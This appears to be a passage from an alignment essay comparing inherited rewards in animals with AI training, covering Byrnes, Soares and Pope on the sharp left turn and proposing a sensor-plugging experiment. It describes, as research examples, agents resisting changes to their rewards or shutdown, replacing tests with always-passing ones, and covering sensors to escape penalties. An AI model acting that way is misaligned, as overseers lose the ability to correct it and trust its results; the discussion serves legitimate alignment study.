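His clearest example of the gap between reward and values is that many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug, even though it would be very rewarding, because they do not want to become addicted. They act on their learned values rather than on what their reward function would favour. Some people go further and change the reward itself. For example, an alcoholic may take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant.

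This is a success for the person, and it shows that learning can protect someone from a danger that inherited rewards would make attractive. But the example is also a warning for designers of artificial agents, because an agent that can anticipate how a reward will change it might act to prevent the change. This could apply even to an aversion that the designer meant to be permanent.

### A spider that has gone out of sight

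Byrnes expects people will one day build what he calls brain-like AI, which would learn by a form of reinforcement learning similar to the brain's. Somebody would then have to write its innate rewards. His spider example shows why this is hard even for a simple danger.

A genome can make the sight of a large spider unpleasant because it can specify a detector for a spider in view, but it cannot do the same for a well-founded belief that a spider is nearby. At first, the unpleasantness may spread to that belief because the two situations are so similar. But if the belief itself never brings a penalty, the learner comes to tell them apart, and the belief stops bothering it. Someone with such a reward function who saw a spider would feel better after closing their eyes, even though the spider was still there.

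The penalty for Kanagawa and Doya's prey seems to have stopped when the predator left their view, so they also had no lasting incentive to keep track of where it had gone.

Byrnes thinks the brain avoids this by generalising before it computes the reward. When the built-in detector finds a real spider, a predictor learns what goes with it. At other times the predictor stops learning but keeps predicting, so a thought that resembles a spider can produce a real penalty. He proposes a similar mechanism for compassion, which would explain why people do not gradually learn to stop caring about absent friends. The mechanism is a hypothesis, and the spider example does not test it.

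He describes several ways in which designers could go wrong:

- The reward may directly pay for something they did not want. A program that earns points for passing tests, for instance, might replace the tests with ones that always pass.
- The reward may depend only on outward behaviour. A penalty for theft then amounts to a penalty for getting caught, and the agent may learn to steal unnoticed.
- Training may fit the agent's desires too closely to the reward, so that it exploits every error in it.
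- Training may stop too early. What the agent wants then depends on the order of its experiences and on how it extends half-learned concepts to new cases.

The last two conflict, and Byrnes says he has no elegant way to resolve this. If an agent with a danger prior keeps learning, it may discover that it can escape the penalty by covering its sensor, but if it stops learning, it may keep a crude idea of the danger that fits only the places it knew when it was young.

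A commenter on the post asks whether a simulation with many agents could search for good reward functions. Byrnes replies that theory first has to identify a set of candidates that includes some good ones. He agrees that setting the strength of each drive would take trial and error, since he would not know how to guess it. But he calls this a terrifyingly hard problem, because the test world will inevitably differ from the real one. Such a search might produce an AI with compassion for other AIs but none for people.

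### Does evolution show what will happen to AI?

Evolution is the best-known case of an outer search that produced capable learners, so people often use it to predict what training will do to AI. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues warn that when a search produces a system that pursues its own objectives, those objectives may differ from the one the search was selecting for.

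Soares makes this argument most forcefully in *A central AI alignment problem*. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on their genes, and it gave them hunger and sexual desire to make them do so. When their descendants became clever enough to understand genetic fitness, they could have started eating and mating for its sake. Instead they invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food. Selection had made them act as though they cared about fitness, but only until they were able to do otherwise.

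Soares expects something similar in AI, because he thinks abilities carry over to new situations better than goals do. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to reason accurately, since those lessons share a logical structure. No comparable structure leads a system towards the goals its designers prefer. For example, developers might train an AI to let people switch it off as a reflex, but nearly any goal is easier to achieve if the AI keeps running. Soares expects the reflex to fail once the AI can plan well enough to notice this. An inherited aversion would be at risk for the same reason whenever it kept a capable agent from its goal.

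He says he is summarising a position more than proving it. He also admits that, inconveniently for his view, most of the evidence he expects to see in advance is already in, so people who doubt the view now will probably keep doubting it until it is too late.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that evolution is the wrong comparison. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, takes a similar view. Evolution selected the brain's reward circuits and learning rules, and each person's values then developed from experience. People today are new learners who grew up in the modern world, not ancestral humans moved into it. That they want different things from their ancestors does not show that a trained system's goals break down in unfamiliar situations.

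Pope also points out that a brain learns far more than evolution does in one generation. If a brain updates twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes a single step. What the individual learned is lost when it dies. AI developers, by contrast, normally put most of their computing power into one long training run and keep the results. Pope argues that to repeat evolution's outcome, they would have to build an inner learner whose objective does not mention human values, let it learn billions of times more than the outer search, and never intervene.

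*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope's standard is too strict, because if a past case stopped counting as evidence whenever its mechanism was understood and absent from AI, we would have to discard most arguments from past cases. This seems right up to a point. Evolution does show that a search for one thing can produce a creature that wants other things, but it is a single case, so we cannot infer from it how likely that outcome is under a different kind of training.

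Pope's reply is also much weaker against methods that search for reward functions. These methods use an outer search to test rewards on many learners, each of which starts untrained and is discarded at the end of its life. This is close to what he says developers do not do. The comparison with evolution is therefore fairer for the agents of Singh, Zheng and their colleagues than for a large language model. These searches differ from evolution mainly in that the agents' lives are short and the designers can watch them.

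*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* tries to reconcile the two camps, partly by comparing how much autonomy each assumes the AI has. People can correct a supervised system when its goals begin to drift, but an autonomous system's goals may drift far before anyone notices. The review's conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

### Does the rat fear the fox or only the smell?

For danger priors, the important question is how an inherited reward shapes what a capable learner comes to want. Much of this dispute is irrelevant to that question, because nobody involved claims that the reward has to make an animal want fitness. The optimal reward problem even predicts that the best reward will often differ from fitness.

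In Soares's example, people who understand fitness perfectly well still enjoy good food and would resist losing that enjoyment. An inherited reward can therefore shape lasting desires even in a very capable learner, and an inherited aversion might last just as well. But condoms let people keep the pleasure of sex without the reproduction that led selection to favour it. A clever rat might likewise get rid of the smell of a fox while still being in danger from the fox itself.

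To test this, researchers could give artificial agents a fixed penalty for sensing a warning cue and let them learn in a world where the cue marks a lethal place. Training would use only agents that had never entered the place, so the penalty would be their only source of information about it. The researchers would then let each agent plug its sensor. If an agent does so and walks into the lethal place, it was avoiding only the signal. If it stays away without the signal, it has learned to avoid the place. It may be doing so only out of habit, so the test should also include a new route or map.

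Repeating this with increasingly capable planners would provide evidence on the dispute. If Soares is right about reflexes, more capable agents should use the plug more often when the lethal place contains something they want. On Pope's account, the result should depend mainly on what the agents experienced while their values were forming. Byrnes's spider example suggests comparing a penalty that responds only to the sensor with one that also responds when the agent predicts the danger. If he is right, agents with the sensor-only penalty should use the plug much more often, because the plug would not stop the penalty for predicted danger.
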